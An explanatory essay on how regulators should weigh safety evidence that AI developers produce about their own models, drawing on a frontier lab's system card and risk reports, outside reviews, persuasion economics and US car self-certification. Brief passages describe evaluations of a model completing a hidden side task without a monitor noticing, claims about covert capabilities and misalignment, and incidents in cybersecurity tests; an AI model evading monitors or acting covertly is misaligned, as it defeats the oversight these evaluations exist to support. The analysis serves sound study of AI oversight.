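# How Regulators Should Weigh Safety Evidence Produced by AI Developers

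## Why do regulators rely on developers' own safety evidence?

In most industries, the company that wants to sell a product has to show that it is safe enough before it reaches the public. The company picks the tests, runs them or hires a laboratory to do so, and writes up the results. It sends the results to a public authority or keeps them on file in case the authority asks. Safety evidence is self-generated when the party that profits from a product's release designed, produced or paid for it. Regulators of vehicles and medicines have worked with such evidence for decades, and governments now encounter it in the safety reports of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level.

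A company that has spent heavily on a product wants to find it safe. Regulators know this but still rely on the company's safety evidence. Most of their reasons are good, but they justify less reliance than companies would like.

### Who did what in one AI submission

On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its Claude model: Fable 5.1 for general use, and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. It also released its *System Card* (2026), which runs to more than 200 pages. A system card is a developer's published report on one model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but several outside organizations helped with the tests for the most serious risks. They were the nonprofits SecureBio, CAIS (the Center for AI Safety) and METR, which evaluates frontier models; the consulting firms Deloitte and Signature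 Science; Dyno Therapeutics, which develops gene therapies; and Frontier Design Group, which helped with a planning exercise.

| Test | Who designed or chose it | Who ran it | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Anthropic with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Anthropic | Anthropic, against a pass mark it set |
| Virology questions with images | SecureBio and CAIS; Anthropic revised the test | Anthropic | Anthropic, against the average expert score |
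| Design of RNA sequences | Dyno with Anthropic | Anthropic | Dyno scored the output; Anthropic set the bar |
| Plan to protect a crop from an engineered disease | Frontier Design Group with Anthropic | The same two | Independent experts |
| Finding the cause of real faults in Anthropic's systems | Anthropic | Anthropic | An AI model, with Anthropic's marking scheme |
| A few AI research tasks | METR | METR | METR, in a text that Anthropic could edit |

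These tests did not count equally. On whether Mythos 5.1 could replace Anthropic's own researchers, they all mattered less than the judgment of Anthropic's staff, who had used the model in their daily work and did not think it came close.

METR (2026) reached a compatible view, but relied mostly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It added a small set of its own tests during ten business days of access. METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of its findings, which Anthropic could then review and edit. It said it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. When the successor model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November, METR (2026) again reported that its agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit its findings.

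Those thresholds come from a safety framework, a frontier developer's own written rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a companion document, the company explains how it meets its legal duties, including those under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. So Anthropic wrote the thresholds, judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the most serious ones, and released the model.

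A system card covers one release, while a risk report presents a developer's argued assessment of how much risk one or more of its models pose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot risk report at Anthropic as practice for obligations that might come later, and published it with one internal review and one by METR. Anthropic published full reports, both titled *Risk Report* (2026), in February and August 2026. The August report's section on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without their overseers noticing. Another is that the company's list of possible threats is sufficient. Several claims rest on sub-claims that have their own evidence.

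This is close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to supply them. A safety case fails if it doesn't conclude that the system is safe enough, whereas a risk report can give any level of risk its writers think the evidence supports.

### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with a user's interest checks it, as when a carmaker inspects its brake supplier or a bank tests an AI model before adopting it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is neither the maker nor a user.

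*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms for what assessors do. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party that may involve both, and it ends in a stated assurance that the company's information is accurate or that the company meets a standard.

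The labels "first-party" and "third-party" are less informative than they look. A laboratory that tests toasters for a toaster company is a third party, but its evidence is still self-generated because the company paid for it. An outsider who takes no fee may also have only the developer's material to work from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the August report itself. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That speaks well of both sides, but a review of this kind can test a report's reasoning and do little to check the facts behind it.

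According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for the same risk report, and published the model's review of the risk assessment. That review is still a first-party assessment.

### Why regulators accept it

The developer has the product, the data and the people who understand both. No outsider could have built the fault-finding test in the table, in which Anthropic places the model at a past moment in the company's own codebase, logs and internal messages and asks it to diagnose a problem that the company's engineers went on to solve. Anthropic could also experiment on a version of the model without its trained-in safeguards, which ordinary customers never see. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's statements may benefit from insider access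 but lack the credibility of someone without a conflict of interest, while outsiders who have that credibility often lack the access they would need to assess the risk.

Regulators also rely on developers because good tests are expensive, and it seems fair that the company expecting the profit should pay for them instead of the taxpayer. To compare models with people on an RNA task, for instance, Anthropic used results from 57 skilled human participants whom Dyno had tested since 2018. But fairness only determines who should pay. A government could charge the developer a fee and spend it on tests that the government chooses.

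Relying on developers' evidence also makes it easier to assign blame. If a company puts its name to the evidence, a court or regulator can hold it responsible when the evidence turns out to be wrong. If a ministry had run the tests, the company could reply that the ministry had passed the product. Anthropic's system card names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, so the authorities there know which company to contact. This reason is strong for products like car brakes, but it weakens as the possible harm grows. The threat of a penalty stops adding deterrence once the penalty is enough to bankrupt the company, and some of the harms in these reports would far exceed what the company could pay.

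Regulators also rely on developers' evidence because public bodies cannot match private pay or speed. The people best able to test a frontier model can usually earn much more by building one. Testing also takes time. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in about its first year, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that its lightest, automated round of tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Its deepest round, with expert attackers and sometimes trials on human users, took several weeks. The institute named tight timelines, particularly before release, as a key challenge, and they have not loosened since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came ten weeks after the system card for the models' predecessors. A regulator that spent a year on each model would finish long after the developer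 had released a newer one.

Brundage and colleagues give a similar reason for not relying entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise, capacity and agility. They want private auditors to fill the gap, though several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies. They also report that testing by the British institute and its American counterpart before release found safety problems that developers then fixed, so government testing can still be useful.

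The AI Security Institute thought the science of evaluation was too young for an independent tester to certify a system as safe. If so, the developer cannot certify it either, since both rely on the same science.

These reasons strongly support having the developer produce the evidence and pay for it, but give much weaker support for letting it choose which tests count or decide alone what the results mean. The developer's expertise is a modest reason to give it those roles, since it often knows best where its product is likely to fail. However, a company would need the same knowledge to choose tests that miss those failures.

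### Four points of distortion

A company's interest in the outcome can distort its safety evidence at four points. A hypothetical company that badly needs its child's car seat to sell can illustrate all four.

*Choice of test.* The engineers suspect that the seat does poorly when another car hits from the side, but the company orders only frontal crash tests, and the seat passes every one.

A company can choose which test results to report. For example, it might crash a car seat twenty times with slightly different belt settings, then report six good runs and omit the other fourteen.

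The company reports all twenty runs, including five in which the dummy's head moved further than the company's own limit allows. It interprets those five results as a problem with the dummy and concludes that the seat is safe.

*Fabrication.* Nobody ran the heat test. An employee copies out last year's figures and changes the date.

Only fabrication involves reporting a false figure, so a regulator who checks every figure against the laboratory's records will catch the copied heat test but miss the withheld results, the choice of crash dummy and the side-impact test that nobody ran. Evidence can also be distorted without anyone lying. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They also mention groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

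Every developer has to make choices at the first three of these points, and Anthropic describes many of its own in its system card, usually with reasons. When choosing tests, the company left out its older automated tasks in AI research because recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them. It plans to drop a test on evading DNA screening because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. It also revised the virology questions so that newer models could use their reasoning settings, which changed the order of two earlier models. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and it is probably right, but they illustrate how easily a small and sensible change can reorder the results.

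Anthropic chose not to report many of its measures of how much AI is speeding up its own research, saying they are sensitive. Its judgment mattered most in interpreting results. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people. In another test, the model had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, the strongest earlier model on such tests. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly weaken its claim about covert capabilities, partly because it had since moved to a stronger monitor.

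Each of these judgements may be correct, but an outside reader has few ways to tell. In both of the last two cases, Anthropic chose the interpretation that left its risk rating unchanged. However, it does not always choose the more favourable interpretation. In August it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it believed that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. It also disclosed the contractor chats in The Next Web's headline, which a company would usually rather not publicise.

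### Who produces the evidence, and whom must the company satisfy?

Who produces the safety evidence is a separate question from whose approval a company needs before it can sell a product, though people who complain that an industry assesses its own products often confuse the two. Drug companies produce most of the evidence on their own medicines, but they cannot sell a new one until a regulator approves it. American carmakers also produce their own evidence and need no one's approval before selling a car.

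| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Whom the company must satisfy before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification (cars in the United States, under federal safety standards) | The maker | Itself; the authority can check cars already on sale |
| Type approval (cars in the EU) | The maker, usually with a test laboratory | An authority, which approves a representative example |
| Drug approval | The sponsor, the company that starts, pays for and answers for the trials | The medicines regulator |
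| Publication duties for AI (California and the EU) | The frontier developer, with some outside testers | Itself; it must publish or file safety documents |

A gatekeeper with the power to refuse approval can check the company's interpretation by reading the same data and reaching its own view. It can also demand tests that the company left out. It is much less able to counter selective reporting, unless it has some way of learning about unreported studies. Where there is no gatekeeper, nobody has to act on what outside testers find. Anthropic writes that its external evaluators' input "contributes" to its risk determinations and launch decisions, which is probably accurate.

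Frontier AI most closely resembles the American car industry, in that the developer produces the safety evidence and decides whether to release the product. But American carmakers certify their vehicles against standards that the government wrote, while Anthropic itself set the thresholds that Mythos 5.1 had to stay under.

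## How far should a favourable result from an interested party be believed?

A favourable test result is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe product would have been unlikely to produce it. That depends on the test, and on what the company could do before it reported the result. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, covers both. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 4 to 1:

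odds of safety after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the reported result is if the product is safe than if it is unsafe. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used such ratios to rank evidence. When a product can only be safe or unsafe, a report is good news if its ratio is above one and neutral if its ratio is exactly one. A neutral report should not change anyone's mind about the product's safety, even if it sounds favourable.

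In the car seat example, suppose with invented figures that the regulator puts the probability that the seat is safe at 0.8 before any test. A safe seat passes the crash test with probability 0.95, and an unsafe one with probability 0.20. The company runs the test once and would report the result either way. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75, which raises the odds of safety from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, and the probability to 0.95. A failure has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.06, and cuts the probability to 0.20.

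### The best of five

Now suppose the company can run five independent tests and report only the best. A safe seat is almost certain to pass at least one. An unsafe seat fails all five with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so the company can show a pass for it with probability 0.67. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.49, and a reported pass raises the probability of safety to only 0.86. A regulator that takes the report for a single honest test will put the chance that the seat is unsafe at 5%, when it is about 14%.

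| Tests run, best one reported | Chance that an unsafe seat shows a pass | Likelihood ratio of the pass | Probability of safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.77 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.80 |

After twenty tries the pass is very nearly neutral news, although the company has reported a real pass on a real test.

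The regulator would have learned far more from all five results, because a report of a single pass looks the same however the other four came out. Four passes and one failure would put the probability of safety above 0.99, three passes and two failures would put it at 0.63, and one pass and four failures would put it at about 0.0003.

The regulator usually doesn't know how many tests the company ran. If it thinks the reported result is equally likely to be from a single test or the best of five, the ratio is about 2.2 and the probability of safety is 0.90. A company that ran one test and reported it is therefore believed less because of what other companies do, which gives it a reason to want a system that lets it prove it ran only one.

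A regulator could also make each test harder to pass. Michaillat and McCloskey, in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, calculate how strict the threshold for statistical significance should be if researchers will do whatever they can to reach it. For the car seat, if unsafe seats passed each crash test only 4.4% of the time, the chance of an unsafe seat passing at least one of five tests would fall back to 0.20. But the regulator has to guess how many tests the company will run, and if the company can run fifty instead of five, the correction is much too small.

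### A second tester

Suppose the company has reported the best of five crash tests, and a laboratory with no stake in the result then repeats the test once. The laboratory would report a failure as readily as a pass, so its pass has the full ratio of 4.75. In this case, that one test is stronger evidence than everything the company submitted. A pass raises the probability of safety from 0.86 to about 0.97, and a failure would lower it to 0.27.

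This holds only if the two sets of tests go wrong for different reasons. A company might test 1,000 seat designs once each, 800 of them safe and 200 unsafe, and report the results honestly. Forty of the unsafe designs pass. If the outside laboratory's errors are independent of the company's, 8 of those 40 also pass the laboratory's test, along with 722 safe designs, so about 1% of the designs that pass both tests are unsafe.

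But perhaps both laboratories use the same crash dummy, and its neck is too stiff to register a certain injury. Then many of the 40 unsafe designs that passed the first test did so because of the dummy, and they will pass again. If 24 of them do, about 3% of the designs with two passes are unsafe. If all 40 do, the figure is about 5%, the same as after the first test. In that case, the regulator has paid for a replication that shows only that the first laboratory wasn't lying, and it needs a test with a different dummy to learn more about the seats.

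A company gains from rerunning a test and reporting only the best result only if the results vary from run to run. If a seat fails because its frame is cracked, it will fail every time, so rerunning the test won't help the company. A regulator should therefore worry most about hidden runs when a test is noisy, and about shared flaws when it gives the same result every time.

### When silence counts as bad news

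A regulator can draw conclusions from a company's silence about its failures. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who may keep quiet but cannot lie. In his example, the seller's boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes the box is empty. Knowing this, every seller with any apples states the true number.

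Milgrom proved much the same result for what he called games of persuasion, and one of his examples was a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. If the argument held for car seats, the company would gain nothing by withholding a side-impact test result, because every company with a pass would publish it and the regulator would treat a missing result as a failure.

Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing. He thought a broad law could do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits will disclose so much that buyers can no longer pick out what matters. A 200-page system card may present its readers with the same problem. But he also warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and asked readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution". Safety evidence often violates at least one of the conditions that he and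 Milgrom relied on.

The regulator has to be able to verify what the company discloses. This is harder with an AI model than with apples, which anyone can count. To confirm that a model did badly on a virology task, a regulator would need access to the model, the task and the version without safeguards. If nobody can check, a developer with a bad result can claim a good one, and the regulator can no longer infer from a company's silence that its product is among the worst.

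For silence to suggest bad results, disclosing good ones must also do the developer little harm. Anthropic withholds figures on its own research speed-up because it says they are sensitive, which is plausible, since they would interest competitors. But a developer with reassuring figures might withhold them for the same reason, so the regulator can't tell from silence whether the figures are reassuring.

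The condition that matters most for regulators, I would argue from the numbers alone, is that they know the evidence exists.

 
*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, in the words of its own example, has a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive.

In one paper, the seller keeps quiet when the result is bad. The buyer cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive, and so thinks better of the product than it deserves.

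In the car seat example, suppose the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the company ran the crash test, and that it would publish a pass and withhold a failure. Silence then has probability 0.525 if the seat is safe and 0.90 if it is unsafe, so the probability that the seat is safe falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If the regulator had known that the company ran the test, silence would have meant failure, and the probability would have fallen to 0.20. This difference is the main argument for making companies register tests before they run them, as sponsors of medical trials often must.

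Sometimes the regulator doesn't know what to ask. Grossman conceded in a footnote that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer has no idea which to raise. Regulators probably face the same problem with new kinds of AI risk.

In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the seller's results, much like a regulator with limited time. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. The same assumption is sensible for anyone reading a selection of benchmark scores, but it does not reveal the omitted results.

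### Persuasion without a lie

Even if a regulator solves all these problems, and the company registers every test, reports every result and never lies, the company can still gain by choosing which test to run.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, explain this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full outcome. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore as likely to be guilty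 as innocent, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60% of all defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

A car seat company can do the same. Say the regulator approves a seat once the probability of safety reaches 0.9. The company's ideal test passes every safe seat, along with as many unsafe ones as the regulator will tolerate, which works out at four in nine. Out of 1,000 designs, the regulator approves all 800 safe ones and 89 of the 200 unsafe ones. The general formula is short:

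chance of approval = prior probability of safety ÷ probability the regulator requires

Here that is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, because a rational regulator's belief after the test must, on average, equal its belief before it. If the belief ends up at 0.9 in 89% of cases and at zero in the rest, the average is 0.8.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating would benefit the sender more, so the formula gives the most a company can achieve against a rational regulator. The regulator can lower that maximum by requiring a higher probability. Raising the requirement from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the number of unsafe designs it approves from 89 to 8.

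The company gains from such a test only because the regulator would otherwise refuse to approve the seat. If the regulator would approve it anyway, an informative test can only hurt the company. A frontier AI developer usually needs nobody's approval to release a model, so it lacks this incentive to test honestly, though it may have others, such as wanting to know the answer.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the interested party commits to a test design and cannot hide the result. They give drug trials as an example, because companies submit their designs to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. Rules against selective reporting therefore do not prevent a party from persuading the regulator through its choice of design. To limit this, the regulator needs a say in the design.

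The company may not even need to choose the design if it can choose when to stop the research. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model a developer that pays for research gradually, with the results visible to everyone. The developer stops and applies as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the regulator to approve. If the results are poor for long enough, it gives up to save money. As the costs of research and delay approach zero, the developer's chance of approval approaches the same ceiling, the prior divided by the cutoff.

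This differs from reporting the best of five, because the regulator also sees the bad results and its beliefs are correct. In the car seat example, a company that failed its first test would need three passes in a row to get back above 0.9. The harm is that the company ends its research at the moment that suits it best, when another month of testing might have changed the answer. Henry and Ottaviani note that the developer could keep its results private and disclose them later in verifiable form without changing the outcome, as long as the regulator can see how long the research lasted. A regulator that learns when testing began and ended is therefore better protected than one that sees only the final report.

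They then compare three arrangements. The developer can apply once, on evidence of its own choosing; the regulator can keep asking for more evidence; or the regulator can commit to a standard in advance. Both sides always do better when the regulator commits in advance than when it keeps asking for more. If research and delay cost nothing, committing in advance also beats letting the developer decide when to apply, and it eliminates mistakes. But when either is costly enough, society does better if the developer decides when to apply, because a demanding regulator makes developers abandon good products too early.

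This result is a weak argument against strict testing, though AI developers could cite it as one because delay is expensive for them. Henry and Ottaviani measure welfare by adding only the developer's payoff and the evaluator's, but the worst harms from a frontier model would fall largely on people who neither built it nor chose to use it. Unless the evaluator counts those people too, the point at which it is just willing to approve is too low.

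All these models also assume that regulators reason perfectly. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which one participant, the researcher, could manipulate the choice of sample to win the approval of another, the evaluator. Researchers behaved much as theory predicts, but evaluators departed from it significantly, and researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate. Real regulators have more training than experimental subjects, but there is little reason to expect them to discount an interested party's evidence by exactly the right amount.

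### Making a bluff unprofitable

The calculations so far took the prior of 0.8 as given. In practice it depends on which products companies submit, and a company's decision to submit depends on the test. Suppose that a company knows its product is unsafe. If the product passes with probability α, approval brings a profit of R and the test costs C, the company expects to make αR − C by trying its luck. A bluff is not worth it when

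α × R ≤ C, or equivalently α ≤ C ÷ R.

Tetenov (2016) derived this threshold for drug approval in *An economic theory of statistical testing*. A regulator that commits to it can keep out every company that knows its product is not worth approving.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a $10 million trial that an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then tested twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective, even though they had passed the same trial. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference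 for Collaborative Science* (2023) builds on this point by treating a company's willingness to pay for a trial as evidence in itself.

Tetenov put the threshold at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, much looser than the usual standards. Bates and colleagues were more worried, because they considered unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs. Their assumptions seem the better guide to deterrence, since a company that wants to bluff will choose a cheap, small trial. For a $50 million trial programme, they found that requiring success in both of two trials deters bluffing on drugs worth $1 billion or $10 billion, but not on one worth $100 billion. A useless drug passes both trials with probability 0.025², or 0.000625. If the regulator accepts success in either trial, the probability rises to 0.0494, which is 79 times as high. This is a smaller version of the best-of-five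 problem, since the company needs only one success in two tries.

AI evaluations probably cost much less than drug trials relative to the profit at stake. The AI figures below are assumptions chosen for comparison.

| | Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $50 million | $1 million |
| Profit from approval | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Highest chance of passing that deters a bluff | 5% | 0.1% |

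To deter a developer from submitting a product it knows is unsafe, the AI evaluation has to be fifty times as hard for such a product to pass. Money already spent on training the model is no deterrent, because it is gone whether or not the developer submits.

Few single tests are that strict. If unsafe products pass each test 20% of the time, as in the car seat example, the regulator could require several passes in a row. Two independent $50 million trials would make a bluff unprofitable, but it would take four independent $1 million evaluations to do the same. About 19% of safe models would fail at least one of the four. If the evaluations share a flaw, an unsafe model that passes one may well pass all four.

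Cheap tests also make selective reporting more tempting. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus ask when a regulator should require stronger evidence because a company has tested several hypotheses. They find that the less extra hypotheses add to the cost of research, the more correction is needed. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is needed, because the expense is already a deterrent. Many AI evaluations are closer to the case where extra hypotheses add no cost, since a developer that has built a test can often run it again for little more than the price of computing.

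A regulator could instead make failing an evaluation more expensive. If unsafe models pass 5% of the time, submitting a model the developer knows is unsafe stops being profitable once the developer has to risk $50 million. A fee or forfeitable deposit could raise the amount at risk to that level. That may be easier than designing a test that only one unsafe model in a thousand can pass.

### Reputation, liability and honest error

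Bates and colleagues note that their calculation omits several things that reduce the profit from passing by luck. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence, patients may sue, and a company caught bluffing may lose the trust of customers and regulators. If a developer expects an unsafe model to cost it $900 million in lawsuits and lost business, approval is worth only $100 million to it, and the threshold for a $1 million evaluation rises from 0.1% to 1%. Without these factors, the rule probably overstates how strict a test has to be for a company with a reputation to protect, though by less where the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay.

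A test strict enough to deter companies that are bluffing about bad products can also deter companies with good products but little money. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) has the regulator choose its threshold to balance wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections.

The most serious omission is honest error. The rule deters companies that know their product is unsafe, but companies seldom know. In the example of the $50 million trial with a 5% threshold and $1 billion of profit, a company certain that its drug is useless would break even by running the trial. If effective drugs pass 80% of the time, a company that gives its drug a 1% chance of working would expect to make $7.5 million. Bates and colleagues accept that the standard should therefore be stricter than their rule requires, but their model does not show by how much. A frontier developer that wrongly believes its AI model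 is safe will submit it at almost any threshold, and the regulator then has only the test itself to rely on.

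## How do car makers certify their own vehicles in the United States?

In the United States, a car maker certifies that its own new cars meet the federal safety standards and attaches a certification label to each one. It can then ship them to dealers and sell them without a regulator reviewing its test results first. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), may later buy a car and test it. The system therefore depends on standards that the government writes and on the maker's fear of failing a later test.

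### The standard and the certificate

Congress created this system with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Under the act, NHTSA issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which numbered more than 60 by 2020. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. The objective terms are usually a numerical limit and a way of measuring it, which leaves a carmaker little room to call a failing result inconclusive. For example, material inside the cabin must not burn faster than 102 millimetres a minute. When a car slides sideways into a pole, the test dummy's head must not score above 1,000 on the head injury criterion, which engineers calculate from the head's acceleration.

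A fixed limit also constrains the regulator. NHTSA (2020) explained in a notice on its test procedures that if the dummy scores 850, the agency cannot call the car's side protection defective based on that score alone, because any score up to 1,000 is safe enough under its own standard. The agency would need other evidence, such as a part that wears out early.

Section 30115 of title 49 of the US Code requires the maker to certify to the dealer, at delivery, that the vehicle complies with every applicable standard. The maker may not issue the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. The certificate is a label on the vehicle. For equipment such as brake hoses or helmets, it is usually the letters "DOT". NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025),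 a handbook for new companies, explains that the agency does not issue approvals.

The duty of reasonable care is flexible. A maker can rely on crash tests, computer simulation, engineering analysis or technical judgment, and the agency has said since the early 1970s that it doesn't require any particular method. It also expects less of a small company than of a large one. Two cars can therefore carry the same label based on very different evidence, and the buyer can't tell what evidence is behind each label.

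The maker has a separate duty to build cars that comply. A company that took reasonable care and still built cars that don't comply may avoid a civil penalty, but it must notify owners and fix the cars for free. This is a sensible way to handle honest mistakes, which the threat of punishment does little to prevent. The regulator can require the repair without proving whether the company lied or made a mistake.

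### How NHTSA checks the certificate

NHTSA has tested vehicles for compliance since 1968. The agency says it chooses vehicles and equipment to test each year, buying the cars from ordinary dealerships after competitive bids and taking the equipment at random from factories, warehouses and shops. Independent laboratories under contract to the agency run the tests, following a detailed procedure that NHTSA also publishes for manufacturers.

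Buying the test car from a dealer prevents the maker from supplying its best one. The maker also does not choose the laboratory. But because the procedure is published, a maker can engineer a car that does well under the test conditions and somewhat worse under untested ones. NHTSA advises makers to test more severely than its procedures specify, to leave a margin, but the standard does not require this.

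A failed test starts an investigation. The maker may inspect the failed car, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff who ran the test. NHTSA asks the maker what its certificate was based on. The failed test counts as evidence of noncompliance unless the maker can rebut it. If the maker cannot, the agency seeks a recall, and in most cases the company agrees to one. If the company refuses, the agency can make an initial finding of noncompliance, hold a public hearing and then order the recall.

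Carmakers also face civil penalties of up to $27,168 for each violation, according to the handbook, and the law caps the total for a related series of violations at well over $100 million. For a large carmaker, the recall itself can easily cost as much.

How well all this deters dishonest certification depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker saves $50 a car, or $10 million across 200,000 cars, by fitting a seat anchor it knows is too weak. A recall would cost $300 a car, or $60 million. Cheating is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. If the government would also impose a $100 million penalty, the break-even chance falls to 10 ÷ 160, or about 6%.

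Suppose that makers sell 300 models, that 40 standards apply to each, and that NHTSA tests 300 of those 12,000 combinations, picked at random, every year. The chance that it tests this car's seat anchors is 2.5% in a given year and about 12% over five years. Cheating would be profitable if the company risked only a recall, but the penalty makes it unprofitable. If the agency halves its testing, the five-year chance drops to 6.1%, and cheating becomes very slightly profitable again. Complaints, crashes and employees can also expose a bad part, so the real chance of being caught is higher. But the example shows why the amount of testing matters even if nearly every car passes.

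### The 2020 notice

In 2016 Google asked NHTSA how the standards would apply to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The agency replied that a maker could not certify compliance with a standard unless NHTSA had some means of verifying it. For example, the test procedure for electronic stability control uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern. That test cannot be run on a car without a steering wheel, so under the 2016 interpretation the maker could not validly certify that the car met the standard.

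NHTSA withdrew that position in its notice of December 21, 2020. It argued that the Safety Act requires cars to meet a level of performance and makers to certify with reasonable care, but does not require makers to build cars that fit the agency's testing machine. NHTSA must follow the test procedures when it checks compliance, but a maker may base its certificate on other evidence. For the stability standard, a maker could use simulation, another way of steering the car, or a different test that shows equal stability.

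The braking standard explicitly requires a foot control, so under the notice a car without a brake pedal fails the standard even if it stops well. Its maker has to obtain an exemption or wait for NHTSA to change the rule.

The notice's reading of the statute is fairly persuasive and matches what the agency had told manufacturers for more than forty years, but it is less reassuring about evidence. During those years NHTSA could nearly always run its own test afterwards, so it hardly mattered how the maker had convinced itself. When the agency cannot test a car, the maker's evidence may be all there is. NHTSA said it could instead ask for the maker's records, repeat the maker's own test, run the parts of the official procedure that still work, or apply its engineers' judgment. Repeating the maker's test would catch an invented result but would probably miss a flaw in the test itself, unless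 the engineers examined the method separately.

### What the enforcement record can tell

Compliance tests have found violations. NHTSA (2023) reported that they had led to recalls of 1.2 million Nissans and 257,000 BMWs with substandard rearview cameras, along with 23,300 child restraints and 99,000 imported headlight bulbs. NHTSA (2025) put the total recalled since 2022 at more than 3.5 million vehicles and items of equipment.

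These are counts of recalled products, and we can infer almost nothing from them about how often products fail. One bad camera design can lead to the recall of a million cars, while a failure in a rare motorcycle helmet might affect a few hundred. To calculate a failure rate, we would also need the number of tests, and interpreting that rate would depend on how the agency chose what to test. If it picks products it already suspects, the rate will be higher than in the market as a whole. A low rate from random picks is weak reassurance if the agency tests only a few products. Sixty random tests without a failure would still be compatible with about 5% of products being noncompliant, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Passing a test also shows compliance with only one of dozens of standards.

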